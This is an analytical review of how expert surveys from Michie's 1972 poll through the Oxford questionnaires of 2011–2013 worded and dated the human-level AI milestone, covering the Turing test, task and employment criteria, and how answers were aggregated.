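# How expert surveys have defined human-level AI, from the 1972 poll to the surveys of 2026

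## Background: three older criteria for human-level AI, and how a survey asks for a date

In expert surveys on human-level artificial intelligence (AI), researchers ask people who work on AI when they expect machines to match humans across a wide range of abilities. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, reported one of the earliest, a 1972 poll of computer scientists, and research groups were still running such surveys in 2026. The forecasts are meaningful only if the organizers define what counts as human-level AI. Experts from the same pool have given dates decades apart when only the question's wording changed.

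The milestone wording is the sentence in a survey that states what must be true for the event to have happened. Organizers call the event by various names, including human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and HLMI, which has stood for both "human-level machine intelligence" and "high-level machine intelligence". A reader can learn little from the name about the wording respondents saw.

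Between 1950 and 2005, AI researchers proposed recognizing human-level intelligence by how well a machine converses, by the intellectual tasks it can do, or by the jobs it could fill.

### Conversation, tasks and jobs

A behavioral criterion judges a machine by what it does, regardless of how it works inside. The classic example comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, whose *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most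 a 70 percent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. The game's weakness is that passing for a person in typed conversation is not the same as being able to do what people do. Turing himself raised the case of a machine whose thinking differs greatly from a human's. He called the objection "very strong" and replied only that it does not apply to a machine that plays well. Hayes, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, later argued that passing the test is not a sensible goal for AI. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, summarized in A Medley of Potpourri's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. That is well past Turing's threshold, but it does not show whether the model could do other things people do, such as keep a company's accounts.

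A task criterion looks at the range of things a machine can do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, gave a very broad version in a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He wrote that it would ultimately be possible to make artificial intelligences "capable of any intellectual task humans can do", and to have them do it faster, more reliably and with more information. He declined to give a date because nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan for it by a specific time. Nobody can test a machine on every intellectual task, however, so other researchers named particular ones, which gives a task-list criterion. Chess was a popular early choice. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes a 1958 passage in which Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core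 of human intellectual endeavor". MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, also lists the "coffee test", in which a robot enters an ordinary American house and works out how to make coffee, and a test in which a robot enrolls at a university and earns a degree. A machine may pass such tests, however, by a method that does not carry over to other tasks. Machines had overtaken the best chess players about fifteen years before MIRI's post, which still put AGI several decades away. Newell and his colleagues had partly anticipated this, allowing that there might be a trick to chess, as the wheel is a trick compared with the human leg.

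An employment criterion judges a machine by the paid jobs it could do. Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" (quoted in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn*, 2020). In a 1957 talk written with Newell, he had instead measured machines by the range of problems "to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). In his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test". He argued that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated" (quoted in Brynjolfsson, 2022). His lecture slides show the two tests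 side by side, with sample jobs ranging from receptionist and housekeeping cleaner to computer programmer. In the article, he first required programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. Later, as MIRI points out, he settled for the capability to automate them, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The criterion's main weakness is that the set of jobs keeps changing, so somebody has to fix a list and a date before anyone can apply the test.

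None of the three criteria depends on what goes on inside the machine, so the task and employment versions are, strictly, behavioral criteria with a stated subject matter. The criteria also overlap, because a machine that could fill any job would have to do jobs that consist mostly of talk.

### The parts of a milestone wording

Turing thought it "absurd" to find out what "thinking" means by way of a Gallup poll. Survey organizers get round the difficulty by fixing the meaning themselves and polling only for the date, which puts a great deal of weight on one sentence. Such sentences differ in seven respects, and an invented example can show all of them:

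> Human-level AI has arrived when machines could do at least nine in ten office jobs, excluding those the law reserves for humans, better and more cheaply than the median person paid to do each job. This applies whether or not any employer would use the machines.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The field of activity in question | Office jobs |
| Coverage | How much of that field the machines must master | At least nine in ten |
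| Comparator | The human against whom the machine competes | The median person paid to do each job |
| Margin | Whether the machine must match that human or do better | Better |
| Cost clause | Whether the machine must also be cheaper | More cheaply |
| Feasibility clause | Whether the ability is enough, without actual use | "Could do", whether or not any employer would use them |
| Exclusions | What respondents should disregard | Jobs that the law reserves for humans |

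Most of these parts move the date in a predictable direction. If every situation that satisfies wording A also satisfies wording B, A is at least as strict as B. A is then at most as likely as B to have been satisfied by any given year, so a consistent respondent will not give A an earlier 50 percent year. Changing "nine in ten" to "every", adding a cost clause, or replacing "as well as" with "better than" makes the example stricter, while exclusions make a wording easier to satisfy. Requiring actual use is stricter than requiring feasibility, because employers cannot hand work to machines that are unable to do it.

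It is harder to decide whom the machine should be compared with. If the example said "a typical adult" instead of "the median person paid to do each job", a bookkeeping program would only have to beat someone who has never kept a ledger, and the bar for every skilled job would drop. Comparing the machine with one person across all jobs would also be odd, since, as MIRI remarks of Nilsson's test, probably no single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. Under most definitions based on employment, a human-level machine has to match a whole workforce of specialists.

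The range of jobs covered also affects the forecast. The example covers only office jobs, so a forecaster can ignore robotics. If it included roofers and cleaners, the forecaster would also have to consider when robots could do physical work such as climbing ladders.

Respondents do not always follow this logic. They have given far later dates when asked about all occupations than when asked about all tasks, although an occupation is made up of tasks.

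### Asking for a date

Few experts would defend a single year, so organizers usually ask how the probability is spread over several years. In a fixed-probability question, the organizer names the probability and the respondent supplies the year. Müller and Bostrom used this type in a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked by what year respondents would see a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent probability "for such HLMI to exist" (HLMI is "high-level machine intelligence"). The 10 percent year is an early date that the respondent thinks unlikely but cannot rule out. The respondent thinks arrival is as likely as not by the 50 percent year, and would be surprised if it had not happened by the 90 percent year.

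In a fixed-years question, the organizer names a span, such as the next 40 years, and the respondent gives a probability. If F(t) is the probability a respondent assigns to the milestone having happened by year t, the fixed-probability form collects the years at which F(t) equals 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the fixed-years form collects the value of F(t) at chosen years. Someone who in 2020 gave 2060 as the 50 percent year should therefore also have given 50 percent as the probability for the next 40 years. In practice, people who get the fixed-years form tend to give answers that imply later dates.

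Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and later organizers have kept this condition. The dates therefore leave out the chance that a war or a collapse halts research. An expert who takes that chance seriously would give a later date without the condition.

The organizers must then reduce many answers to one. Some respondents think the event will never happen, and how their answers are counted depends on whether the organizers use the median or the mean. Suppose five people give 50 percent years of 2035, 2040, 2050, 2100 and "never". The median, or middle answer, is 2050, because "never" can be ranked last without a numerical value. The mean can't be calculated until the organizers decide what to do with "never". If they drop that respondent, the mean of the other four is about 2056 and the median falls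 to 2045, so the group appears to expect the event sooner. If the 2100 answer were 4000 instead, the mean of the four would be 2531, while their median would still be 2045.

Müller and Bostrom faced both problems. Their form accepted any year up to 5000 and had a box for "never", and they left the "never" answers out of their averages. They note that their medians are always earlier than their means because outliers can only be late. Of 170 respondents, seven ticked "never" for the 50 percent year, which makes little difference, but 28 did so for the 90 percent year. If the other 142 all named a year, the median of all 170 would be at about the sixtieth percentile of those 142 answers, probably later than the 90 percent median they published.

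Later surveys have combined answers differently. For the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the organizers fitted gamma distributions to the responses and read the 50 percent year off the aggregate curve. A gamma distribution is a smooth curve for quantities that cannot fall below zero, such as the number of years until a milestone, and it trails off slowly toward later years. Its total probability is always 100 percent, so it implies that the milestone will eventually arrive and cannot represent an answer of "never". The 50 percent year on the aggregate curve is also a different quantity from the median respondent's 50 percent year, so comparing an older survey with a newer one requires checking which of the two each survey reports.

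### Descent and resemblance

Two milestone wordings can look alike because one team borrowed from the other, or because both arrived at the same fairly obvious idea. Showing that one definition came from another requires evidence, usually a citation next to the definition, a stated intention to reuse or revise an earlier survey, or a phrase too particular to recur by chance. The supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) is a model case. It reports that the team consulted all previous surveys of AI experts and based its definition on one of them, which it cites and quotes before explaining how the new version is more demanding. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) is nearly as clear. It cites Müller and Bostrom, declares a wish to "update and enlarge upon" their survey, and follows their definition almost word for word.

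A survey may take one part of its questionnaire from an earlier survey without taking the rest. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) included a fixed-years question written to mirror one from 2016 and repeated the condition about scientific activity verbatim, but it gave most respondents a new milestone wording. Müller and Bostrom say they phrased their questions so that readers could compare the answers with earlier polls, including Michie's, but they deliberately coined a new term for the event. Their definition is based on human professions, much as Simon's forecast and Nilsson's test are based on work and jobs. Their reference list includes neither Simon nor Nilsson, and they mention the Turing test without citing Turing's paper. They may well have known Nilsson's article, but this evidence shows only that their definition resembles his employment test.

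## The polls of 1972, 2006 and 2009: adult human level, simulated intelligence, and a list of tests

Müller and Bostrom wanted readers to be able to compare their results with those of earlier polls, which is difficult because the earlier polls were about quite different events. In 1972 computer scientists estimated when a machine would show the intelligence of a human adult. In 2006 the audience at an anniversary conference voted on when machines would simulate all of human intelligence. In 2009 a small group of specialists estimated separately when machines would pass a conversation test, pass a school test and do scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize.

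### 1972: a computing system at "adult human level"

Michie (1973) reported the first of these polls at the end of *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, a *Nature* article based on lectures he had given in London the previous November. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he could only record samples of opinion. The respondents were sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, says on its *Michie Survey* page that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

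The milestone wording appears only in the caption of a graph. Respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". They also estimated the time to three lesser events: "significant industrial spin-off", contributions from machine intelligence to brain studies, and contributions from brain studies to machine intelligence. Michie did not explain any of the four further, though the caption may shorten the wording that respondents read. Asked about consequences, most respondents thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. On the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs, about half of those who replied chose "negligible", most of the others "substantial" and a few "overwhelming".

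Because the article has a graph but no table, later writers have had to supply the numbers. Müller and Bostrom give five values for the adult-level question, which they label percentages: 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25. These add up to 62, leaving 38 percent of the group unaccounted for.

The column almost certainly lists numbers of people under the wrong heading, which means about five of the sixty-seven scientists gave no answer. The 17 cannot be a percentage of sixty-seven, since eleven people are 16 percent and twelve are 18 percent. The five values add up to 62, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts put the number of respondents at sixty-three. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, also remarked that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet turned out wrong. That fits if the values are head counts, because 44 of 62 people, or 71 percent, chose fifty years or longer. It would not fit if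 only 44 percent had.

| Years until a system at adult human level | People | Share of the 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

The correction raises the share who expected to wait more than fifty years from a quarter to 40 percent. It also eliminates the missing 38 percent, who could have been mistaken for people who answered "never". The median answer is fifty years, or 2022.

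That middle answer is rough. As Grace observed, there seem to have been only five options, so someone who expected to wait 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. If respondents took the options as upper limits, "50" could mean anything over 20. There was apparently no option for "never", so anyone who thought the event impossible had to pick "more than 50" or skip the question. Respondents also gave no probabilities, so an answer of 50 years could be a best guess or the time by which they thought success was nearly certain.

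Grace used the result to argue that the experts of 1972 were not especially optimistic, since respondents in most later surveys expected to wait thirty to forty years. She also found that one collection of early forecasts had entered the poll twice. The second entry came from *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which includes a table that appears to show the same data. Her argument is a sound correction to the idea that early researchers always promised success within twenty years, but the comparison with later surveys is weaker. It assumes that "adult human level" meant the same event that later respondents had in mind, and nobody knows what the respondents of 1972 had in mind. Whether the nineteen people who answered "50" were right about 2022 depends on how the phrase is defined.

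The programs described in Michie's own article varied widely in ability from task to task, which left much to decide about what counted as human level. By 1972 a program called DENDRAL outperformed postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compounds, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play like a good county player. The robot programs at Edinburgh, where Michie worked, could pack simple objects onto a small surface and stack rings on pegs. Michie thought robotics looked easy only because people practice its tasks all their waking lives without noticing. He wrote that there are human amateurs at chess, but that "every man is a Grandmaster" at finding his way around and coordinating hand and eye.

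The adult standard is therefore low for chess and very high for running an errand. A respondent who took intelligence to mean reasoning could reasonably give a much earlier date than one who included moving about a house. A respondent who thought first of conversation would have had to consider another of Michie's examples, in which councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". To work out who "they" are in each case, a program needs knowledge of almost every part of social and political life.

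All three of the older criteria (conversation, tasks and jobs) fit the phrase equally well, but the word "exhibiting" makes it a behavioral criterion, since a machine only has to show the intelligence. Michie dated the field's birth to a paper Turing wrote in 1947, but he did not connect the poll with Turing's imitation game, so the evidence supports only a resemblance between the two.

Just before the poll, Michie had set out a far more exact standard. Two years earlier, also in *Nature*, he had discussed building an "integrated cognitive system" in software, and he now listed what a laboratory model of one would have to do. It should be able to:

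1. form an internal representation of its task environment that captures the features relevant to action;
2. use the representation to make plans and carry them out;
3. look selectively at its surroundings as it acts, so that it can choose between the branches of a plan;
4. recover when a step goes wrong;
5. cope with complex and ill-structured environments;
6. accept new goals and work out its own approach to them;
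7. use its record of successes and failures to revise and extend the representation by induction.

Michie did not count a program as artificial intelligence unless it could do most of these things. He agreed that the guidance software that took the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon was a masterpiece, but he gave it a significant mark only on the third item. Its programmers had written routines for every probable situation, so it did not need to plan. He thought a trip to the tobacconist and back was much harder, because the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the weather wet. A vehicle that could explore Mars without help would need all seven abilities.

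Nothing in Michie's account suggests that the respondents saw this list. It could not have replaced the phrase in the poll on its own, because it names seven abilities without giving a level of performance or a human standard for comparison. Michie thought that complete working models "at the most primitive level" were not very far off, and he treated the further step to "near-human intellectual performance" as a separate topic, so respondents polled on the seven items alone would have been predicting an earlier event. Combined with a human standard, though, the list could have made the question much clearer, for example by requiring the machine to do all seven things in the everyday situations an adult manages.

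Unlike the phrase in the poll, the list also addresses what is inside the program, in its first item. Michie called the Apollo system "sub-intelligent" because of the kind of internal model it had. By that standard, a machine that behaved perfectly well could still fail because of how it worked.

### 2006: simulating "every other aspect of human intelligence"

In July 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the 1956 summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. More than 100 researchers and scholars attended, according to Dartmouth College's *Artificial Intelligence Coined at Dartmouth*. Müller was one of them. The audience included all the living participants of the workshop, a few theoreticians, and a group of graduate students funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Over three days the organizers asked the audience 39 multiple-choice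 questions, which people answered on wireless voting devices. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from the organizers, James Moor and Carey Heckman, and printed three questions from the first day.

One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, six chose "within 10 years", three chose 11 to 25 years and fourteen chose 26 to 50 years. Fifty, or 41 percent, chose "more than 50 years", and another fifty chose "never".

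The organizers took the wording of their question from the proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955 to raise money for the workshop. The proposal started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006), a report on AI@50, quotes the sentence at the start. The conference program also includes it, and a copy from Dartmouth College (2018) labels it the goal proposed for AI. As far as the published results show, the organizers did not cite the proposal next to the question, but it is almost certainly the source. The words "learning", "every", "aspect", "other" and "simulate" appear in both, though in a different order, and the conference was held to celebrate that workshop.

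The organizers changed the conjecture's meaning in three ways when they turned it into a forecast. First, McCarthy and his colleagues had written about what is possible in principle, while the voters had to say when machines would actually be able to do it. Second, the organizers added the word "human", which the conjecture lacks, and so gave the milestone a rough standard of comparison. Third, McCarthy and his colleagues had claimed that for any feature you choose, somebody could build a machine to simulate it. That could be true even if each feature needed its own machine and the last one took a thousand years. The voters of 2006 had to date the moment when machines could simulate every feature, so a single difficult one, such as a sense of humor, would be enough to push the date back or rule it out.

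The proposal also contains a more concrete passage. *AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006), a report in the college newspaper, The Dartmouth, quotes the aim of making machines "use language, form abstractions and concepts", improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". A poll question based on the last of these aims would have defined the milestone by the tasks machines can do, close to McCarthy's later phrase about any intellectual task humans can do. The organizers instead chose the broader sentence, which asked about the whole of intelligence and left each voter to decide what that includes.

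AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, suspected that some voters might have read the question as partly about whether machines could be conscious. He also pointed out that many of the voters were probably students. If he was right about consciousness, some of the fifty "never" votes express a view in the philosophy of mind and have little to do with what machines will be able to do. Voters could also have understood "the earliest" as either the first year in which the event might conceivably happen or the year in which they expected it to first happen. Those dates are very different, roughly the year by which the event has a 10 percent chance of happening and the year by which it has a 50 percent chance.

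Müller and Bostrom also printed the other two questions, which give some idea of how much the sweeping phrase mattered. One was when "we" would understand the basic operations, or mental steps, of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The other was the same question about the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organized.

| Question at AI@50 | Within 50 years | Later | Never | Votes |
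|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 19% | 41% | 41% | 123 |
| We understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 49% | 29% | 21% | 89 |
| We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 46% | 40% | 14% | 110 |

About half the voters expected that within fifty years science would know enough about the brain's architecture to simulate human thought, but only a fifth expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by then. These views are compatible, since building the machine might take decades after the science is done. The "never" votes are harder to explain that way. Suppose that everyone who voted on the architecture question also voted on the simulation question. Then thirteen people voted only on simulation, so at least 37 of the fifty who thought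 full simulation would never come also voted on architecture, where only fifteen people chose "never". At least 22 people must then have believed that science would one day know enough but that machines would never achieve the full simulation. Some may have expected the mental steps to remain a mystery. Others may have objected to the word "every", or believed that intelligence includes more than thought. We can't tell from the votes which explanations are right, and the supposition about who voted may not hold exactly.

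The polls of 1972 and 2006 are weak evidence of any change in experts' confidence. In 1972, 40 percent expected to wait more than fifty years, and at AI@50 in 2006, 81 percent chose "more than 50 years" or "never". But the AI@50 voters were asked about a stricter milestone, could explicitly answer "never", and were a very different audience.

The question changed again as other writers repeated it. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) gave it as "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" and said the poll had seven questions. AI Impacts reproduced the same version. This version omitted the words about learning, which are among the clearest signs that the question came from the 1955 proposal. A reader who knew only the shortened form could easily take it for an ordinary question about human-level AI.

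### 2009: three tests and a step beyond them

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers working directly toward artificial general intelligence. Eleven respondents were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others did research for companies or independent organizations. All but four were active in AI research. They answered on paper, under their own names. AI Impacts cautions in *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) that people who attend such a conference probably expect human-level AI sooner than most experts do.

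The organizers did not ask for the date of human-level AI. They named four milestones, which Goertzel and colleagues describe as:

- passing the Turing test, which means holding a conversation so well that people take the machine for a human;
- matching the problem-solving of a third-grade pupil, who is about eight or nine years old;
- "performing Nobel-quality scientific work";
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence.

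For each one, respondents gave a best estimate and the years by which they saw a 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent chance. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) say in *How long until human-level AI?* that they adapted their questionnaire from earlier studies of expert judgment outside AI, particularly a 2006 study in which climate scientists estimated the effect of airborne particles. In the 2010 magazine article, they said they knew of only two earlier polls on general AI, AI@50 and an online survey from 2007, so nothing suggests that they drew on Michie's.

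Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, list the median dates for the first three milestones:

| Milestone | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade level | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality research | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The 50 percent dates are the medians of the respondents' best estimates. The small assumption here is that each best estimate is the date by which the respondent thought the chance was 50 percent. AI Impacts found one respondent for whom this does not seem to be true.

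The organizers wrote that, going by how people develop, one might expect Nobel-level science to take much longer than the social conversation of a Turing test. A child learns to talk, goes to school and only much later, if ever, does original research. By asking about each test separately, the organizers could find out whether the experts expected machines to follow the same order. The medians suggest that they did, with primary school first and the Nobel Prize last.

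The individual answers show much less agreement. Respondents broadly agreed only that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as another milestone, and Goertzel and colleagues were "somewhat surprised" by how far they differed on the rest. One expert thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test because a machine with superior abilities has to hide them to pass the test. Another thought both would require the same intelligence, but that the machine would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion to pass as a person. A third had doubts about the school milestone, saying that progress in language processing might enable a program to pass a third-grade exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

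The first two comments repeat an objection Turing raised, that a machine might think very differently from a human. Such a machine might do everything people do and still fail the test because it calculates too fast or never gets bored. A forecaster who takes this objection seriously will expect machines to reach human-level ability before they pass the Turing test, and one who thinks a program could pass by clever talk alone will expect the reverse.

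Separate milestones gave the organizers events that someone could, in principle, check, for example by giving a machine a third-grade exam. But the published descriptions leave room for dispute. Goertzel and colleagues describe the school milestone as solving problems as well as a third grader, whereas Müller and Bostrom describe it as passing a third-grade exam and AI Impacts as passing an online test. The difference matters because, as the third expert's doubt suggests, a program could pass an exam years before it matched the child. "Nobel-quality" is also a matter of judgment, since a prize committee may honor a discovery decades later.

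During the survey, some respondents asked which version of the Turing test the organizers meant. The organizers told them to think of an hour-long test, since chatbots might pass a five-minute one through tricks. They gave this instruction aloud, so respondents who did not ask may have had the five-minute version in mind, and the 2040 median may combine forecasts for two different tests. In the 2025 experiment in which judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human, the conversations lasted five minutes. As a forecast for the five-minute version, the 2040 median was fifteen years too late. The experiment did not test the forecast for the hour-long version.

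Accounts also differ on what passing the Turing test was supposed to prove. Müller and Bostrom write that the organizers assumed the test captures "all and only" the intelligent behavior of humans. AI Impacts concluded that the organizers had in mind a test of normal social conversation. The second interpretation fits the evidence better. If the test covered all intelligent human behavior, it would already include scientific discovery, and the organizers would have had no reason to expect Nobel-level work to come so much later.

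Respondents were not told which milestone counted as human level. The first three milestones compare a machine with a child of eight or nine, an ordinary person making conversation, and one of the best scientists in the world. Michie's unexplained "adult" probably falls somewhere between the child and the scientist. The fourth milestone, going beyond the human level, most needs a definition, because nobody can say when a machine has passed a level that hasn't been defined. A machine could also reach any of the first three without being able to do most of the work adults are paid for.

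The medians also cannot be combined into one date, but they do set limits. If human-level AI requires all three abilities, a consistent respondent's 50 percent year for it can be no earlier than that respondent's year for Nobel-quality work, so the group's median could not have been earlier than 2045. If any one of the three is enough, the same reasoning puts the median at 2030 or earlier. The choice of definition alone therefore moves the median by at least fifteen years.

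Baum and colleagues nevertheless reported that most of the experts expected human-level AI "within upcoming decades". In their magazine article, they wrote that AI@50, the online survey of 2007 and their own survey broadly agreed, and that all three suggested significant numbers of informed people think AI at or beyond the human level is likely around the middle of the century or sooner. This is a generous reading of AI@50, where only 23 of the 123 voters expected full simulation by 2056. The respondents at AGI-09 were estimating dates for easier events than the simulation of "every other aspect of human intelligence", and they had chosen to attend a conference devoted to building such machines. Either fact could explain the gap between the two groups, but the surveys don't provide enough information to tell which one does.

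Goertzel, one of the organizers, was not persuaded that a list of tests could track progress. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, saw "fairly obvious candidates" for measuring the final achievement, including the Turing test, but found no good test for the stages in between. They suspected that this was because of how the parts of an intelligent system depend on one another. If they are right, a machine that does as well as a third grader on an exam may be no nearer to adult ability than one that fails it.

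## The Oxford questionnaires of 2011 and 2012–2013: from cognitive tasks to most human professions

The organizers of the AGI-09 survey never told respondents which of their tests, if any, counted as human level. Two years later, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute gave their respondents a one-sentence definition based on the mental work a machine could take over from people. By September 2012 Nick Bostrom, who worked on both Oxford questionnaires, had replaced it with one based on professions. He and his co-author asked for dates in the same way and kept the initials of the event's name.

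### 2011: "virtually all cognitive tasks"

On January 16, 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom gave a paper questionnaire to participants at the institute's Winter Intelligence conference. Thirty-five people responded, or about 41 percent. Just before the first question, the questionnaire defined "human-level machine intelligence" (shortened to HLMI in their report) as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that require "scientific creativity, common sense, or social skills".

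The word "cognitive" excluded manual work. "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, so readers could leave out some tasks, most naturally those that look hardest for a machine. Naming the three hard abilities ruled that out. A program that could translate, keep accounts and prove theorems, but could not tell when a customer was joking, would not qualify.

Bostrom had already used nearly the same list to define superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and gives "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" as examples of such fields. In 2011 "practically every field" became "virtually all cognitive tasks", and "general wisdom" became "common sense". The other two abilities kept the same wording and the same places in the list. The 2011 report cites only two earlier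 surveys and does not mention the 1998 article, but Bostrom worked on both texts and the wording is so close that the 2011 definition almost certainly descends from the definition of superintelligence.

The change of purpose made the definition easier to meet. In 1998 the machine had to be much smarter than the best human brains, while in 2011 it only had to substitute for "humans", and Sandberg and Bostrom did not say which ones. A substitute for a physicist has to do physics at a professional level, but a substitute for people in general might need only the scientific creativity of an ordinary adult, which for most purposes is very little.

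The median years were 2028 for a 10 percent chance of HLMI, 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2150 for a 90 percent chance. The middle half of the answers for a 50 percent chance ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. These figures exclude two respondents who thought HLMI impossible. Three others put its eventual probability between 50 and 90 percent, so they gave no year for 90 percent.

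Sandberg and Bostrom compared these dates with the AGI-09 medians and called their own respondents "clearly somewhat more pessimistic". The difference in wording could explain much of the gap. The 2009 respondents gave separate dates for conversation, schoolwork and Nobel-quality science, and the latest of the three medians was 2045. The 2011 definition combined social skills and scientific creativity with nearly everything else the mind does. Its median was only five years later, which is weak evidence that the 2011 respondents were more pessimistic about the same event.

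Respondents shared a definition of HLMI but disagreed about what would show that it was near. One question asked them to name a milestone after which they would expect HLMI within five years. One person chose intelligence equal to that of a child of seven or eight. Others chose the intelligence of a toddler or a rat, an emulated monkey brain, victory in an Oxford Union-style debate, or an AI that could do AI research as well as a human. The only event on the form that needed no definition was a win by IBM's Watson over two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5 percent chance, and it won.

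### 2012–2013: "most human professions"

The second questionnaire went to 549 people in four groups, and Müller and Bostrom collected 170 responses in stages between November 2012 and the months after May 2013. The form began by defining HLMI, which now stood for "high-level machine intelligence", as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...".

Müller and Bostrom explained the choice by the difficulty of asking anything in this field without a long explanation or "resistance" from some of the people invited. They thought "human-level intelligence" was an elusive notion that provoked such resistance, and that nobody could say for certain what intelligence is or whether it can be measured on one scale. They gave three reasons for their definition:

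- it rests on what a machine can do, so it is a behavioral criterion;
- it avoids the notion of a general "human level";
- it uses a newly coined term.

They also kept the terms "artificial intelligence", "singularity" (a supposed point at which machine progress becomes explosive), "artificial general intelligence" and "cognitive system" out of it, because they feared these would tie the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. The worry was reasonable, since one of the groups they surveyed was committed to building artificial general intelligence and another contained many skeptics.

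The attempt to avoid bias only partly succeeded. The form was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and the invitation said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, which it named as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. A recipient with strong feelings about the subject could guess where the questions were leading. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Since he objected to the premise, a different choice of term would not have satisfied him.

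The definition also keeps a human standard while avoiding the phrase "human level". Müller and Bostrom asked about the machine's performance job by job rather than its overall intelligence. In summarizing the results, however, they wrote that experts expected AI systems to "reach overall human ability", which is close to the idea they had set out to avoid.

Müller and Bostrom considered it an advantage of their wording that a machine meeting it could very likely pass a classic Turing test. Presumably this is because a machine that can do the work of teachers, lawyers and shop assistants has to hold a conversation. But if "most" professions means just over half, the machine might be unable to do the ones that require conversation. To pass the test, it would also have to feign human limits, which no employer would want. The claim therefore can't be much stronger than "very likely."

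In terms of the seven parts of a milestone wording, the two Oxford definitions compare as follows.

| Part | 2011 | 2012–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cognitive tasks | Human professions, manual ones included |
| Coverage | "Virtually all", with three hard abilities named | "Most" |
| Comparator | "Humans", otherwise unspecified | "A typical human" |
| Margin | Good enough to substitute | "At least as well as" |
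| Cost clause | None | None |
| Feasibility clause | Implied by "can" | Implied by "can" |
| Exclusions | None | None |

Neither definition is stricter than the other. A program that excelled at cognitive tasks but had no body could meet the 2011 definition and fail the later one, if most professions require a body. Conversely, a machine that could do just over half of all jobs but no science could meet the later definition and fail the 2011 one. The definitions alone therefore do not determine which one should be forecast for a later date.

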